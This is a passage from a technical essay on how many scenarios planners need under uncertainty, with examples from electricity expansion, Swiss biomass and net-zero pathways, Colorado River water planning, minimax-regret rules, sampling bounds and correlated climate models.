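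Scott first planned with one uncertain input at a time and calculated the value of the stochastic solution, the expected saving over a plan made for average conditions. He then tested the same plans with all four inputs uncertain. A negative value means that the plan did worse than one that ignored uncertainty.

| Input treated as uncertain in the plan | Saving if only that input varies ($ million) | Saving if all four inputs vary ($ million) |
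|---|---|---|
| Cost of renewables and storage | 23 | 109 |
| Demand | 15 | −93 |
| Carbon price | 36 | −145 |
| Gas price | 58 | −8 |
| All four | – | 275 |

Planning for all four uncertainties together saves $275 million, while the savings from planning for each one separately add up to $132 million. *Long-term uncertainties in generation expansion planning* (Scott, Silva and colleagues, 2021, journal version) puts the difference at 109%. In three of the four single-input plans, uncertainty led the model to build more renewable capacity, but with all four inputs uncertain it built less. Someone who studied the inputs one at a time would have misjudged both the size and the direction of the effect.

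The 109% figure applies to only one case. With high, central and low values taken from published forecasts, the combined saving was 67% above the sum of the separate savings. Among subsets of the inputs, it ranged from 70% below the sum for demand and the carbon price to 125% above it for the gas price, the carbon price and building costs. Interactions can therefore make the combined saving smaller or larger than the sum, and a planner can't tell which without varying the inputs together.

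Planning for several uncertain inputs together does not require a huge ensemble. Scott compared plans that used four values for a single input with a plan that used two values for each of the four inputs, or 16 scenarios. On 1,000 new futures, the 16-scenario plan saved $569 million compared with planning for average conditions. The best single-input plan, which varied the gas price, saved $446 million, and the other three lost money. Using three values for each input, or 81 scenarios, raised the saving to $693 million.

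How the planner uses the scenarios matters at least as much as how many there are. Scott also found the best plan for each of the 81 scenarios separately and averaged the results. The averaged plan cost $289 million more than the plan for average conditions, because each of its 81 parts assumed perfect knowledge of one future. The separate plans took 35 minutes to compute and the joint one took more than eight hours, so planners have a strong incentive to use the worse method. AEMO also optimises for each scenario separately, but it avoids this error because it does not average the paths.

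### When the distant future cannot change the first step

The first-step argument does not depend on how wide the range is. In some problems, the best move today is the same whatever happens after a certain date. Modigliani and Hohn (1955), in *Production Planning Over Time*, studied this in factories deciding how much to produce now and how much to keep in stock. Holt later cited their work as evidence that a firm should forecast up to the point when its stock will be lowest and it is most likely to run out.

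A battery owner can sometimes choose the best moves for the next few days without knowing later prices. Suppose the owner can fill or empty the battery completely in a day, without losses, and starts with it empty. Power costs 20 on Monday, 60 on Tuesday and 10 on Wednesday, and nobody knows the prices after that. If the owner wants an empty battery on Wednesday night, the best plan is to buy on Monday and sell on Tuesday, for a profit of 40. If the owner wants a full battery, the best plan is to do the same and refill on Wednesday, for a profit of 30. The moves for Monday and Tuesday are the same in both cases, so forecasts for Thursday and beyond don't affect them.

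*How long is long enough?* (2024), a paper on scheduling energy storage, defines a *forecast horizon* as a planning period whose best opening decisions, such as those for the first 24 hours, remain the best whatever prices follow it. The horizon usually depends on a bottleneck. *Further Results on Planning Horizons in the Production Smoothing Problem* identifies two, an empty store and a full one. At either point the past no longer matters, because the amount in store is the same whatever happened before.

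*Rolling Horizon Policies in Multistage Stochastic Programming* (2021) has a looser test for problems with random futures. A horizon is long enough if planning further ahead would reduce the expected cost by no more than the planner is willing to lose. Discounting gives later costs less weight, which makes this test easier to meet. *Optimising for the long game* (Ruiz Manuel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a €1,000 cost in 2050, seen from 2010, counts as €671 at a discount rate of 1%, €142 at 5% and €22 at 10%. A high enough rate makes almost any distant scenario irrelevant. But the choice of rate is a value judgement about future generations, and people who disagree about it will also disagree about how far ahead to look.

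Discounting also does not fully remove *end effects*, the distortions that appear when a model stops too early. Ruiz Manuel and colleagues explain that if a model's horizon ends soon after an investment, the model counts the investment's full cost but only part of its use. This favours gas turbines, which are cheap to build and expensive to run, over wind, solar and hydropower.

### How lock-in brings the distant future back

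A grid is never empty, so past decisions keep mattering. A line or dam built in 2027 will still be there in 2050 and will affect what is worth building then. In *Low-regret pathways for the energy transition under uncertainty*, Wiest, Turan and colleagues (2026) modelled Switzerland's route to net-zero emissions and found that the best energy system for 2050 depends on the path the country has followed up to 2035. Holt's condition covers this case, in which today's action changes later actions that themselves depend on distant conditions.

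When assets last a long time, later investments matter less to the first decision. *An Optimal Multiple Stopping Approach to Infrastructure Investment Decisions* (2015) examines a series of investments that each last a fixed number of years. If they last 20 years or more, the later ones hardly affect when to make the first, because discounting shrinks their value. At lifetimes of 5 to 15 years, one or two later investments change the first decision considerably. But the owner of a 40-year power line still has to think about demand over those 40 years.

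A planner also needs several scenarios to calculate the value of being able to revise a plan later. Dent, French and Zachary (2020), in *Decision making for future energy systems*, a report for Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, consider a project that could go ahead now, in a year's time or never. If new information will arrive within the year, the only decision today is whether to build now or wait. That decision is simpler, but it still depends on the futures in which waiting would be better. For the toy utility, waiting until demand is known is worth up to 40, the value of perfect information. A planner who looks only at the middle scenario finds a cost of 100 either way and would pay nothing to wait.

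The first-step argument holds when the planner can easily revise the decision, or when a bottleneck removes the link between today's move and later conditions. The planner can check this by sharply changing the assumptions about the distant future and seeing whether the first step changes. If it doesn't, more scenarios about the distant future won't help with today's choice. The false-precision argument is a good reason to distrust the decimal places in a large ensemble's results, but not a reason to prefer a small ensemble.

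Dent and his co-authors reached a similar conclusion for Britain in 2020. They thought the four national energy scenarios might be enough for buying reserve capacity a few years ahead, a decision essentially about one quantity. For network decisions with consequences lasting 40 years or more, they called four scenarios "quite inadequate". They recommended analysing a core set in detail and adding many extreme scenarios, some only roughly sketched, to find out which decisions fail.

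## Do few scenarios suffice when there are only a few options?

The second argument for small ensembles concerns the number of options instead of the time horizon. A planner choosing among three power stations needs to know only which one demand in 2050 will favour, not what that demand will be. The number of scenarios needed would then depend on the number of options, and a planner with few options would need few scenarios.

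### Where each option wins

Suppose the toy utility can again build only 60, 100 or 140, with *p* = 4. The *break-even point* between two options is the future in which they cost the same. For a smaller capacity a and a larger capacity b, it is the demand

d = a + (b − a) / p.

Building 60 and building 100 break even at a demand of 70, and building 100 and building 140 break even at 110. So building 60 is cheapest when demand is below 70, building 100 when it is between 70 and 110, and building 140 when it is above 110. These ranges are the options' *decision regions*, the sets of futures in which each option is cheapest.

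A scenario helps the planner choose only by showing which region the future might fall in and how much is at stake there. The utility could write hundreds of scenarios about heat pumps, factories and population, but if demand exceeds 110 in all of them, building 140 is the better choice in every one. If demand is above 140, a new scenario does not change the stakes either. Building 100 costs 120 more than building 140 whether demand is 140, 160 or 300, because each unit of demand above 140 adds the same amount to the shortage under both options.

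Break-even points can also show whether a disagreement about demand affects the decision. Two experts who forecast demands of 130 and 200 would both build 140. If they forecast 90 and 130 instead, they would build different amounts, and the choice depends on how likely each forecast is. Building 100 rather than 140 saves 40 if the lower forecast is right and loses 80 if the higher one is, so the utility should build 140 if it gives the higher forecast more than a one-in-three chance.

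One option *dominates* another if it costs no more in any future and less in at least one. A dominated option is never the single cheapest, so the planner can drop it without knowing any probabilities. If one option dominates all the others, any scenario in which it costs less than each of them leads to the right choice, but that scenario alone doesn't show that the same option is best in other scenarios.

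But it is a mistake to drop every option that has no region. Suppose one plant costs nothing if gas is cheap and 10 if gas is expensive, a second has the opposite costs, and a third costs 4 either way. The third plant is never the cheapest, but it has the smallest maximum regret and, if both gas prices are equally likely, the lowest average cost. A planner who optimises for each scenario separately and keeps only the winners will never consider it. AEMO partly guards against this by varying the three winning paths before it ranks the candidates.

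### Three capacities or any capacity

When the utility could build any amount, the scenarios of 60 and 140 alone determined the minimax-regret plan of 120. At that capacity x, the regret from building too much if demand is 60 (x − 60) equals the regret from building too little if demand is 140 (3(140 − x)). If the planner raises the high scenario to 160, the equation becomes x − 60 = 3(160 − x) and the plan rises to 135, so each unit added to the high scenario adds three quarters of a unit to the plan.

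With only 60, 100 and 140 on offer, the rule picks 140 in both cases, and the largest regrets stay at 240, 120 and 80. This supports using few scenarios, because a large error in a scenario can leave the choice from a short list unchanged. But the short list protects against errors in only one direction. If the high scenario falls below 130, the largest regret of building 100 drops below 80 and the rule switches to 100. The planner still has to know whether the high scenario is above or below 130, which is not far from its original value of 140.

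The stable choice may also be worse than an option left off the list. When any capacity is possible, the largest regret is 60 for building 120 and 80 for building 140. If the utility could really build 120, shortening the list to three sizes would leave it with a worse plan and make the scenarios look more adequate than they are.

### The few scenarios that fix a minimax plan

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, show that the pattern with two decisive scenarios is general. Suppose a plan consists of n quantities, such as the capacities of n power lines, and the planner can vary each one continuously. If the regret in each scenario has a single valley and the minimax plan is unique, then at most n + 1 of the scenarios determine it, and the planner could delete the others without changing the answer.

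This works because any change to the minimax plan raises the regret in some scenario above the current maximum. With one quantity, the planner can only move up or down, so two scenarios are enough to rule out every change. With two quantities, the planner can move in any direction on a plane, and three scenarios can rule out every direction. By the same pattern, ten lines need at most eleven scenarios.

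Even when a planner has only one quantity to choose, two scenarios are generally not enough to start with, because the planner has to solve the problem with a larger set to find out which two determine the choice. Anderson and Zachary therefore treat the result as a warning. Minimax rules spare planners from assigning probabilities, but replace that task with "a similarly arbitrary choice of a very small number of specific scenarios".

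Their example is the British capacity auction for the winter of 2019–20. In 2015 the system operator had to recommend how much generating capacity to secure. It priced a megawatt-hour of unserved energy at £17,000 and a megawatt of new capacity at £49,000, so in any single scenario another megawatt was worth buying if the grid would need it for more than about 2.9 hours that winter. The operator used five main scenarios and 14 variations on matters such as the severity of the winter. Minimax regret gave 47.8 gigawatts, and Anderson and Zachary found that two of the 19 scenarios, the most extreme variation in each direction, determined this number. Changing the five main scenarios would not have affected the result unless one of them became more extreme than those two.

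The operator based further tests on this analysis in 2017, and they did not change that year's recommendation. In 2021, however, a government-appointed expert panel was still concerned about how extreme the two deciding scenarios were.

The theorem does not cover lists of separate options. Anderson and Zachary show this with an example that has five scenarios and three projects, X, Y and Z. The planner can accept or reject each project, which gives eight options. All five scenarios matter, although one might expect four to be enough for three yes-or-no decisions.

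| Scenario left out | Projects that minimax regret selects | Largest regret of that choice, all five scenarios counted |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 9 |
| A | X and Y | 10 |
| B | X, Y and Z | 10 |
| C | X and Z | 12 |
| D | Y | 12 |
| E | Z | 10 |

Leaving out one scenario can therefore lead to five different wrong choices, including building everything instead of nothing. The wrong choices are only a little worse by the measure in the last column, where their largest regret is 10 to 12, compared with 9 for the right choice. Anderson and Zachary also built the example to be unstable. In the toy problem, dropping the high scenario changes the rule's choice from 140 to 100, but dropping either of the other two leaves it at 140.

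### How many random scenarios a list of options needs

Some planners draw scenarios at random from probability distributions and choose the option with the lowest average cost. Homem-de-Mello, Shapiro and Kleywegt (2002), in *The Sample Average Approximation Method for Stochastic Discrete Optimization*, worked out how many draws make that choice reliable when the list of options is finite. Shapiro (2003), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Approach to Stochastic Programming*, restates the result with its constant. If the planner solves the sampled problem exactly, it is

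N ≥ (3σ² / ε²) · ln(M / α).

A planner compares M options across N scenarios and accepts a chance α of choosing wrongly. Let ε be the gap in expected cost between the best option and the closest option the planner would count as a mistake, and let σ² be the largest variance of the cost difference between a mistaken option and the best one. The chance that any given mistaken option looks best in the sample is at most e^(−Nε²/3σ²). With M options, the chance that some mistaken option looks best is at most M times as large. Setting that bound equal to α gives N = (3σ²/ε²) ln(M/α).

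In the toy problem with equal probabilities, building 140 beats building 100 by 13.3 on average. The cost difference between building 60 and building 140 has the largest variance, about 17,070. For three options and a 5% chance of error, the formula gives 288 × ln 60, or about 1,180 scenarios.

Shapiro calls the bound too conservative for practical calculations, and it is far too high here. The sample leads to the right choice whenever more than a quarter of the draws have high demand, and about 90 draws are enough for that to happen 95% of the time. The bound is useful for showing how the required number of draws changes, so the next table keeps the variance at 17,070 and the chance of error at 5%.

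| Gap between the best option and the next | 3 options | 34 options | 1,000 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26.7 | 290 | 470 | 710 |
| 13.3 | 1,180 | 1,880 | 2,850 |
| 6.7 | 4,720 | 7,510 | 11,410 |

Having few options reduces the number of scenarios needed a little, but having a clear winner reduces it much more. Going from 3 options to 1,000 multiplies the number by only 2.4, while halving the gap between the best option and the next best multiplies it by four. AEMO's cut from more than 1,000 combinations to a shortlist of 34 would reduce the number needed by about a third.

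Near-ties need the most scenarios, but choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal options also does the least harm. Suppose the utility would accept an average loss of 13.3. Either 100 or 140 is then acceptable, and the utility needs to rule out only 60, which is 80 worse than the best option. The same formula gives 33 scenarios instead of 1,180. A planner can often solve the problem of near-ties by deciding in advance how large a loss is worth avoiding.

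Running every option on the same scenarios also helps, as Shapiro points out, because the planner only needs the difference between two costs. The costs of building 60 and building 100 both rise when demand is high, so some of the variation cancels in the difference. The variance of the difference is about 22,760 when each option has its own scenarios and 5,690 when they share them, so sharing gives the same precision with a quarter as many scenarios.

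A small sample can lead to the right option and still give a poor estimate of its profit. Homem-de-Mello and Bayraksan (2013), in *Monte Carlo Sampling-Based Methods for Stochastic Optimization*, consider a seller who buys stock at 5, sells it at 6 and recovers 1 for each leftover item. Demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. The best order is 2 or 3 items, with an expected profit of 1.50. One sample of 30 draws gave an estimated profit of 2.50 but still led to an order of 3. They also took 1,000 samples of 270 draws each, and every sample led to an order of 2 or 3. When demand could take any value, the order based on 270 draws was still typically off by about 0.3, compared with a best order of 2.23.

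Even with only a few options, a few scenarios are not enough if a rare event determines which option is best. Kleywegt and Shapiro give an example with three options in an earlier version of *The Sample Average Approximation Method for Stochastic Discrete Optimization*, which can be read as a choice about insurance. A disaster has a probability of 1 in 101. A gamble earns 1 in an ordinary year and loses 200 in a disaster. An insurance policy costs 2 in an ordinary year and pays 100 in a disaster. The third option, doing neither, is best because the other two each lose about 1 on average.

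If the sample contains no disaster, the gamble looks best. If it has 50 draws or fewer and at least one is a disaster, the insurance looks best. No random sample of up to 50 scenarios can therefore lead to the right choice, even though there are only three options. Kleywegt and Shapiro can make the required number as large as they like by making the disaster rarer and larger. The formula reflects this through σ², which grows with the size of the disaster. A planner who knew the odds would need only two scenarios, one ordinary and one disastrous, with the right weights.

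### Written scenarios instead of random ones

Most planners write their scenarios. *Simplified models for multi-criteria decision analysis under uncertainty* (Durbach, 2010) tests how much utility decision-makers lose by using such shortcuts, meaning how much less the chosen option is worth to them. Durbach simulated invented decisions on a computer and compared choices based on full probability distributions with choices based on simpler summaries, including averages, variances, quantiles and scenarios. (A quantile is a level that the outcome stays below with a given probability, such as 5% or 95%.) Durbach also ran a choice experiment with people and applied the simpler methods to three real decisions.

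From the three kinds of evidence together, Durbach concluded that using any of the simplified formats in place of full distributions can be justified. Quantiles were the most promising and variances the least. Scenarios gave "relatively poor approximations", and Durbach recommended them mainly for helping people understand where uncertainty comes from and what it leads to. Errors in the inputs made all the simplified methods considerably worse.

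Durbach's findings give limited support to using few scenarios when there are few options. The simplified methods became more attractive relative to full distributions as the number of options and criteria grew, while the argument for using few scenarios with few options would suggest the opposite. Using quantiles also saves a planner little computing, because estimating the 5% and 95% levels of an option's cost from a model usually takes many runs.

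### Five ways to use Swiss biomass

Switzerland has a limited supply of biomass (wood residues, manure, sewage sludge and other wet waste) that it could turn into heat, electricity, fuels, hydrogen or chemicals. In *Low-regret Strategies for Energy Systems Planning in a Highly Uncertain Future*, Wiest, Nolzen and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 scenarios with different demands, prices, technology costs and fuel imports, and calculated the cheapest net-zero energy system for 2050 in each. The best uses of biomass differed widely across the scenarios, with biofuel production ranging from 0 to 24.8 terawatt-hours a year.

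They then trained a decision tree, an algorithm that sorts cases by a series of thresholds, to group the 1,000 results into five strategies. Finally, they ran the model in every scenario with each strategy imposed and recorded the regret in millions of Swiss francs a year. For comparison, they did the same with today's use of biomass, which goes mostly into low-temperature heat and combined heat and power plants.

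| Strategy | Share of scenarios in which it is best | Average regret | Regret exceeded in 10% of scenarios | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuels and chemicals | 26.2% | 39 | 115 | 562 |
| Chemicals | 26.2% | 65 | 197 | 816 |
| Biofuel | 20.9% | 59 | 150 | 702 |
| Hydrogen | 11.7% | 186 | 351 | 593 |
| Biomethane | 10.6% | 55 | 96 | 677 |
| Today's use | 0% | 3,206 | 4,215 | 5,310 |

Today's use has a regret of at least 1,454 in every scenario, which is more than any of the five strategies has in any scenario. Each of the five therefore beats today's use in all 1,000 scenarios, and any one scenario would have been enough to reject today's use.

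The ranking of the five strategies is much less certain. Hydrogen has the second-lowest maximum regret but by far the highest average regret. Biomethane is best least often, but it has the second-lowest average regret and does best on the 10% measure. The size of an option's decision region is therefore a poor guide to how well it does outside that region. Mixing fuels and chemicals is best or joint best on every measure except one.

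For this choice, a single scenario would have captured nearly all of the benefit. Going by the table, a planner who drew one of the 1,000 scenarios at random and adopted the strategy that does best in it would have an average regret of about 70 million francs a year, compared with 39 million for the fuels-and-chemicals strategy and 3.2 billion for today's use. The extra 31 million is less than 0.1% of the cost of the Swiss energy system, which is roughly 40 billion francs a year, judging by the percentage increases that Wiest and colleagues report.

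The comparison makes the five strategies look better than they might perform in practice. Each strategy sets only minimum and maximum amounts for a few uses of biomass, and the model chooses everything else in the energy system with full knowledge of the scenario. A planner would have to make many of those choices in advance. Today's biomass use is fixed at exact amounts for all eight uses, so part of its large regret may come from that rigidity.

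Wiest and colleagues also drew the decision regions as maps. Each map divides two uncertain inputs into seven ranges each and shows which strategy has the lowest average regret in each of the 49 squares. Hydrogen does best only where Switzerland can permanently store a lot of carbon dioxide, because making hydrogen from biomass releases the biomass's carbon. Where storage is scarce, the chemicals strategy does best because it puts the carbon into products. Fuels and chemicals together do best near the centre of the ranges. A planner who is sure that plastic recycling will stay below 70% can ignore the squares above that level.

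Each square holds only about 20 scenarios, so an ensemble of 1,000 gives a rather coarse picture of where the boundaries lie. No single input explains much of the regret, which comes mostly from combinations of inputs. The study also draws all its inputs independently, though in reality some would move together. The authors acknowledge this weakness, and their 2026 study of Swiss pathways makes it possible to examine it.

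### Options that nobody listed

More scenarios cannot reveal a good option that is missing from the list. *Multichoice Modeling* (Kozlova, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Finnish mortgage offer for €250,000 over 25 years. The interest rate was variable, and the borrower would usually negotiate only the bank's margin. An ordinary risk analysis put total interest at roughly €50,000 to €100,000 in normal times and up to about €160,000 in a crisis. This shows how bad the contract could be but does not identify an alternative.

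Kozlova and colleagues then added choices that the bank had not proposed. The borrower could follow the 3-month or the 12-month market rate, buy a cap on the interest rate, and fix either the monthly payment or the length of the loan. Even in normal times, the best and worst combinations differed by about €20,000.

Loans with fixed payments cost less than loans of fixed length in normal times but more in a crisis, because high rates then lengthen the loan. The market rate is easier to choose, because the 3-month rate was cheaper in normal times and the choice made almost no difference in a crisis. A loan of fixed length tied to the 3-month rate did well in both scenarios, whereas the bank's default had fixed payments and the 12-month rate.

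This case also shows why a planner should not judge scenarios by how much they change the total. Whether a crisis happened accounted for 85% of the variation in the interest bill. The market rate and the payment scheme together accounted for less than 3%, but they were what the borrower could choose.

In a second case, the list contained inputs to a cost model instead of actions a company could take. The company makes 3D-printed concrete parts, and varying one input at a time in a model of its unit cost suggested that the price of concrete mattered most. The company could not simply choose a lower price, but it could buy a new mixer or pump, which would allow it to use cheaper concrete. When Kozlova and colleagues modelled the possible purchases instead of the inputs, the pump, a printing head and the mixer were the most influential. The printing head added almost nothing once the company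 had the pump. With the pump, the mixer and the cheapest concrete, the unit cost could fall from €4,572 to below €1,700.

Adding options does not always change the choice. In a third case, an invented company takeover, the original plan of buying immediately and integrating fully still had the highest average value when compared with alternatives such as buying in stages and integrating only partly.

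Longer lists do require more computing. Kozlova and colleagues recommend multiplying 100 model runs by the number of combinations of choices and by one more than the number of uncertain inputs. For the eight variable-rate mortgages and one uncertain input, that makes 1,600 runs. This is consistent with Shapiro's logarithm because each of these runs tests one combination in one future, while Shapiro's N is the number of futures in which the planner tests every option. With Shapiro's method, doubling the list adds only a few scenarios but more than doubles the number of runs.

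A planner who uses minimax regret needs to take particular care over the list of options, because adding an unwanted option can change the winner, as the rented plant did for the toy utility. Anderson and Zachary prove that any option that wins outright in at least one scenario can be made the minimax-regret choice by adding a suitably designed dummy option. A firm that bids for several projects could exploit this. One remedy they suggest is to measure regret in each scenario against the median option instead of the best, because a single extreme dummy has much less influence on the median.

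## Do correlated uncertainties reduce the number of scenarios or models needed?

The Swiss biomass study drew every uncertain input independently, so a scenario could combine cheap solar panels with expensive batteries, but the same wages and raw material prices affect the cost of both. The third argument for small ensembles is that if uncertainties move together in this way, many combinations will hardly ever occur, and a few scenarios can cover the rest.

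The argument applies to correlated inputs, such as the prices and demands a planner feeds into a model, but not to correlated models. Rival models can give similar results because they share a mistake, so their agreement doesn't show that one of them is enough.

### Many inputs, few drivers

*Correlation* measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 (one rises whenever the other falls) through 0 (no link) to 1 (they always rise and fall together). Suppose a planner gives each of 23 energy technologies a low, a central and a high construction cost. If the costs are independent, there are 3²³, or about 94 billion, combinations. If a single *driver*, such as the general price of labour and materials, sets all 23 costs, there are only three. The *effective dimension* of the problem, the number of independent directions in which the future can vary, has fallen from 23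 to one.

Correlation also makes the extreme scenarios more realistic. The chance that all 23 costs fall in the top third of their ranges is one in 94 billion if they are independent and one in three if they all follow one driver exactly. When the costs share one driver, a planner can therefore learn a lot from a low, a central and a high scenario.

However, the total cost becomes more uncertain. If two costs each have a standard deviation of 20 and a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of their sum is

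√(20² + 20² + 2ρ · 20²).

If the costs of two technologies each have a standard deviation of 20, their total has a standard deviation of 28 if the costs are independent, 35 if their correlation is 0.5 and 40 if they are perfectly correlated. For 23 such costs, it is 96 if they are independent and 460 if they are perfectly correlated, because with perfect correlation a high cost for one technology no longer tends to offset a low cost for another. A planner who uses few scenarios because the inputs are correlated should therefore place some of them far from the centre.

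Correlation can make it easier to choose between options even as it makes the total harder to predict. If the two costs belong to two rival power plants, the standard deviation of the difference between them is 28 when the costs are independent and zero when they always rise and fall by the same amount. The benefit disappears if the options depend on different cost drivers, for example if one needs a lot of equipment and the other a lot of imported gas.

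### A thousand Swiss pathways from six drivers

Wiest and colleagues used common drivers in their 2026 study of how Switzerland could reach net-zero emissions by 2050. They write that a modeller would ideally specify how likely every combination of inputs is, but that these probabilities are generally unknown and the data to estimate them are lacking. They instead chose six drivers: population, the economy, technology costs, import costs, environmentally friendly behaviour and climate change. They drew 1,000 scenarios spread evenly over each driver's range. For every fifth year from 2030, they also drew one of eight historical weather years, 2016 to 2023.

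A model then found the cheapest route to net zero in each scenario. This produced 6,000 snapshots of the energy system, one for each scenario in each of six years, each described by 72 measures such as gigawatts of solar power or the share of homes with gas boilers. Three composite directions account for 87% of the variation among the snapshots. That figure overstates how simple the uncertainty is, because the largest direction, with 63%, follows the transition from today's system to a clean one, which happens in every scenario. The other two capture most of the differences between scenarios. One, with 16%, separates heat pumps from gas boilers, and the other, with 8%, separates solar farms in the Alps from those on open land elsewhere.

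Wiest and colleagues sorted the snapshots into six representative states of the energy system. The 1,000 pathways followed only 20 sequences of these states, and the five most common covered 79% of the scenarios. In 2030, 99% of the pathways were in the same state. They split in 2035, when 59% relied on open-field solar power and 39% were building alpine solar farms. By 2050, 48% still heated most homes with gas and removed the resulting carbon dioxide, while 52% had switched mainly to heat pumps.

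The agreement in 2030 is partly due to coarse sorting, since a seventh state would have split the 2030 group in two. A small ensemble would still have revealed the main alternatives. Given these shares, five scenarios drawn at random would include both ways of heating homes in 2050 about 94% of the time.

Wiest and colleagues then imposed three of the sequences on all 1,000 scenarios and calculated the regret of each. *Gas and removal* keeps gas boilers throughout. *Early electrification* builds alpine solar farms by 2035 and reaches the heat-pump state by 2045. *Late switch* follows the gas route until 2040 and then electrifies by 2050. The regrets in the table are in billions of Swiss francs over the whole transition.

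| Strategy | Share of scenarios in which it has the lowest regret of the three | Average regret | Average regret in its worst 10% of scenarios | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas and removal | 54% | 2.43 | 6.30 | 13.08 |
| Early electrification | 39% | 3.21 | 6.62 | 8.60 |
| Late switch | 7% | 2.97 | 5.46 | 11.60 |

The choice depends on the planner's attitude to risk. A planner who cares only about the average would choose gas and removal, one who worries about the worst tenth of futures would choose the late switch, and one who applies minimax regret would choose early electrification. The average regrets are 0.5% to 0.6% of the total cost of about 505 billion francs, so a planner who accepts an average regret of that size could pick any of the three.

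The late switch is easy to miss in a small ensemble. It was the cheapest route in only 7% of the scenarios, so a planner would need about 42 random scenarios for a 95% chance of including at least one where it is cheapest. Yet it protects best against the worst tenth of futures.

Technology costs affect the regrets most. In the 20% of scenarios with the cheapest technology, early electrification has an average regret of about 1.9 billion francs, compared with about 4.3 billion for gas and removal. In the 20% with the most expensive technology, early electrification averages about 5.6 billion, and gas and removal about 1.7 billion. Behaviour and import costs have the next largest effects, followed by the other three drivers. A planner who trusted this result could concentrate on scenarios that differ in technology costs.

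### What the path to 2035 changes

Wiest and colleagues also fixed only parts of a strategy and let the model choose the rest. Here are the average regrets in billions of francs.

| State in 2035 | 2050 left open | Mostly gas heating in 2050 | Mostly heat pumps in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left open | 0 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Open-field solar | 0.82 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| Early alpine solar | 1.20 | 2.96 | 1.99 |

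If the path is left open, the two destinations, gas heating and heat pumps, cost nearly the same. After early investment in alpine solar farms, gas heating has about 1 billion francs more regret than heat pumps. The regret of combining that path with gas heating is also about 1 billion francs higher than the sum of their separate regrets (1.20 + 0.76 billion). So early clean investment can lock a country in too, and a planner who compared only the 2050 systems would miss this.

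Also committing to the states in 2040 and 2045 raises regret from 1.50 to 2.43 billion for the gas and removal strategy, and from 1.99 to 3.21 billion for the early electrification strategy. About 40% of the regret of the full strategies therefore comes from fixing the middle of the transition in advance.

### If the drivers are only partly in control

In the main analysis, every technology gets cheaper or more expensive together, and a driver that starts high stays high until 2050. Wiest and colleagues tested the first of these assumptions by repeating all 1,000 optimisations with weaker links. They gave the driver a weight ω between 0 and 1 and calculated each parameter's position in its range, on a normal scale, as

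z = √ω · z(driver) + √(1 − ω) · z(own).

Each parameter follows its driver exactly if ω is 1 and is independent of it if ω is 0. The square roots keep the variance of z at 1, so ω changes the correlation between parameters but not the range of each one. Two parameters with the same driver have a correlation of ω on the z scale.

When the links were relaxed, the average cost fell slightly, from 505 to 498 billion francs, but its standard deviation fell from 31.6 to 23.9 billion. Nearly all the narrowing was at the expensive end, because the most expensive scenarios required every cost to be high at once. The 95th percentile fell from 557 to 538 billion, while the 5th percentile hardly changed (455 and 458 billion).

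With weaker correlation, the energy systems became more varied, mainly in 2035 and 2040. Assuming full correlation therefore exaggerates the uncertainty about cost and understates the variety of plans that could be cheapest. This weakens the case for a small ensemble, because a planner chooses among plans. The average pathway hardly changed, and Wiest and colleagues conclude that their six states remain meaningful. But they did not recalculate the regrets with weaker correlation, so the ranking of the three strategies still depends on assuming full correlation.

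They did not relax the second assumption, that each driver keeps its position until 2050, so no scenario has cheap technology in 2035 and expensive technology in 2050, or a sudden loss of imports. Wiest and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Guevara, Babonneau and Homem-de-Mello, in which investors could adapt to what they observed when trends persisted, while values that were independent from year to year led to excess capacity.

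### Independence is an assumption too

Planners who don't know how their inputs are linked often treat them as independent and every value in a range as equally likely. In water planning this is called a *scenario-neutral* approach, because it seems to avoid any judgement about which futures are likely. Quinn and colleagues (2020), in *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?*, tested it on the upper Colorado River basin, where hundreds of users hold rights to a limited supply. (A later section covers the US government's own analysis of the river.)

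They assessed the users' exposure to shortages with four sets of scenarios. The first varied water conditions independently around recent history, the second followed climate projections, and the third followed reconstructions of the river's distant past. The fourth also varied conditions independently, but over a range wide enough to include the other three. The most important factors and the ranking of users by robustness both differed between the sets. According to Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, the distribution of shortages and the choice of factors to monitor could "vary starkly". Water managers use such results to decide which warning signs to watch.

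The range assumed for a factor can, by itself, change which factor looks most important. If two independent factors add equally to a shortage and have equal ranges, each accounts for half of the shortage's variance. Doubling the range assumed for one raises its share to 80%, even though the river has not changed.

Correlation can reverse a robustness ranking. Suppose plan A fails only if the river's flow is in its lowest third and demand is in its highest third, while plan B fails in 20% of futures for unrelated reasons. If flow and demand are independent, plan A fails in 11% of futures and looks more robust than plan B. If hot, dry weather causes both, so that the lowest third of flow always coincides with the highest third of demand, plan A fails in 33% of futures and plan B looks better. Adding scenarios that sample flow and demand independently would only give a more precise estimate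 of the 11%.

An earlier conference abstract on the same problem, *The deep uncertainties of designing scenarios to assess vulnerabilities under deep uncertainty* (2019), included social and economic factors and took both ranges and correlations from past climates and climate projections. It concluded that designing the scenarios is deeply uncertain too. Eos reports that Quinn and colleagues advise planners to consider many competing hypotheses, since nobody can know which scenarios are most plausible. For a planner with few scenarios, this suggests making at least two small sets that assume different correlations between the inputs, instead of one larger set with a single assumption about them.

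### Ten models that count as two

Different climate models often share errors. *Combining interdependent climate model outputs in CMIP5* (2020) describes an approach that splits a model's error into its deviation from the models' consensus and that consensus's deviation from the real Earth. Averaging more models reduces only the first part, which differs between models.

Suppose each of n models has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. The sum of the errors has n variances and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing by n² gives the error variance of the average:

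[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

As n grows, the second term disappears but ρσ² remains. The average of m independent models would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of models*:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between models, three models count as 1.5 independent ones and ten count as 1.8. The effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, which is two here, however many models are added.

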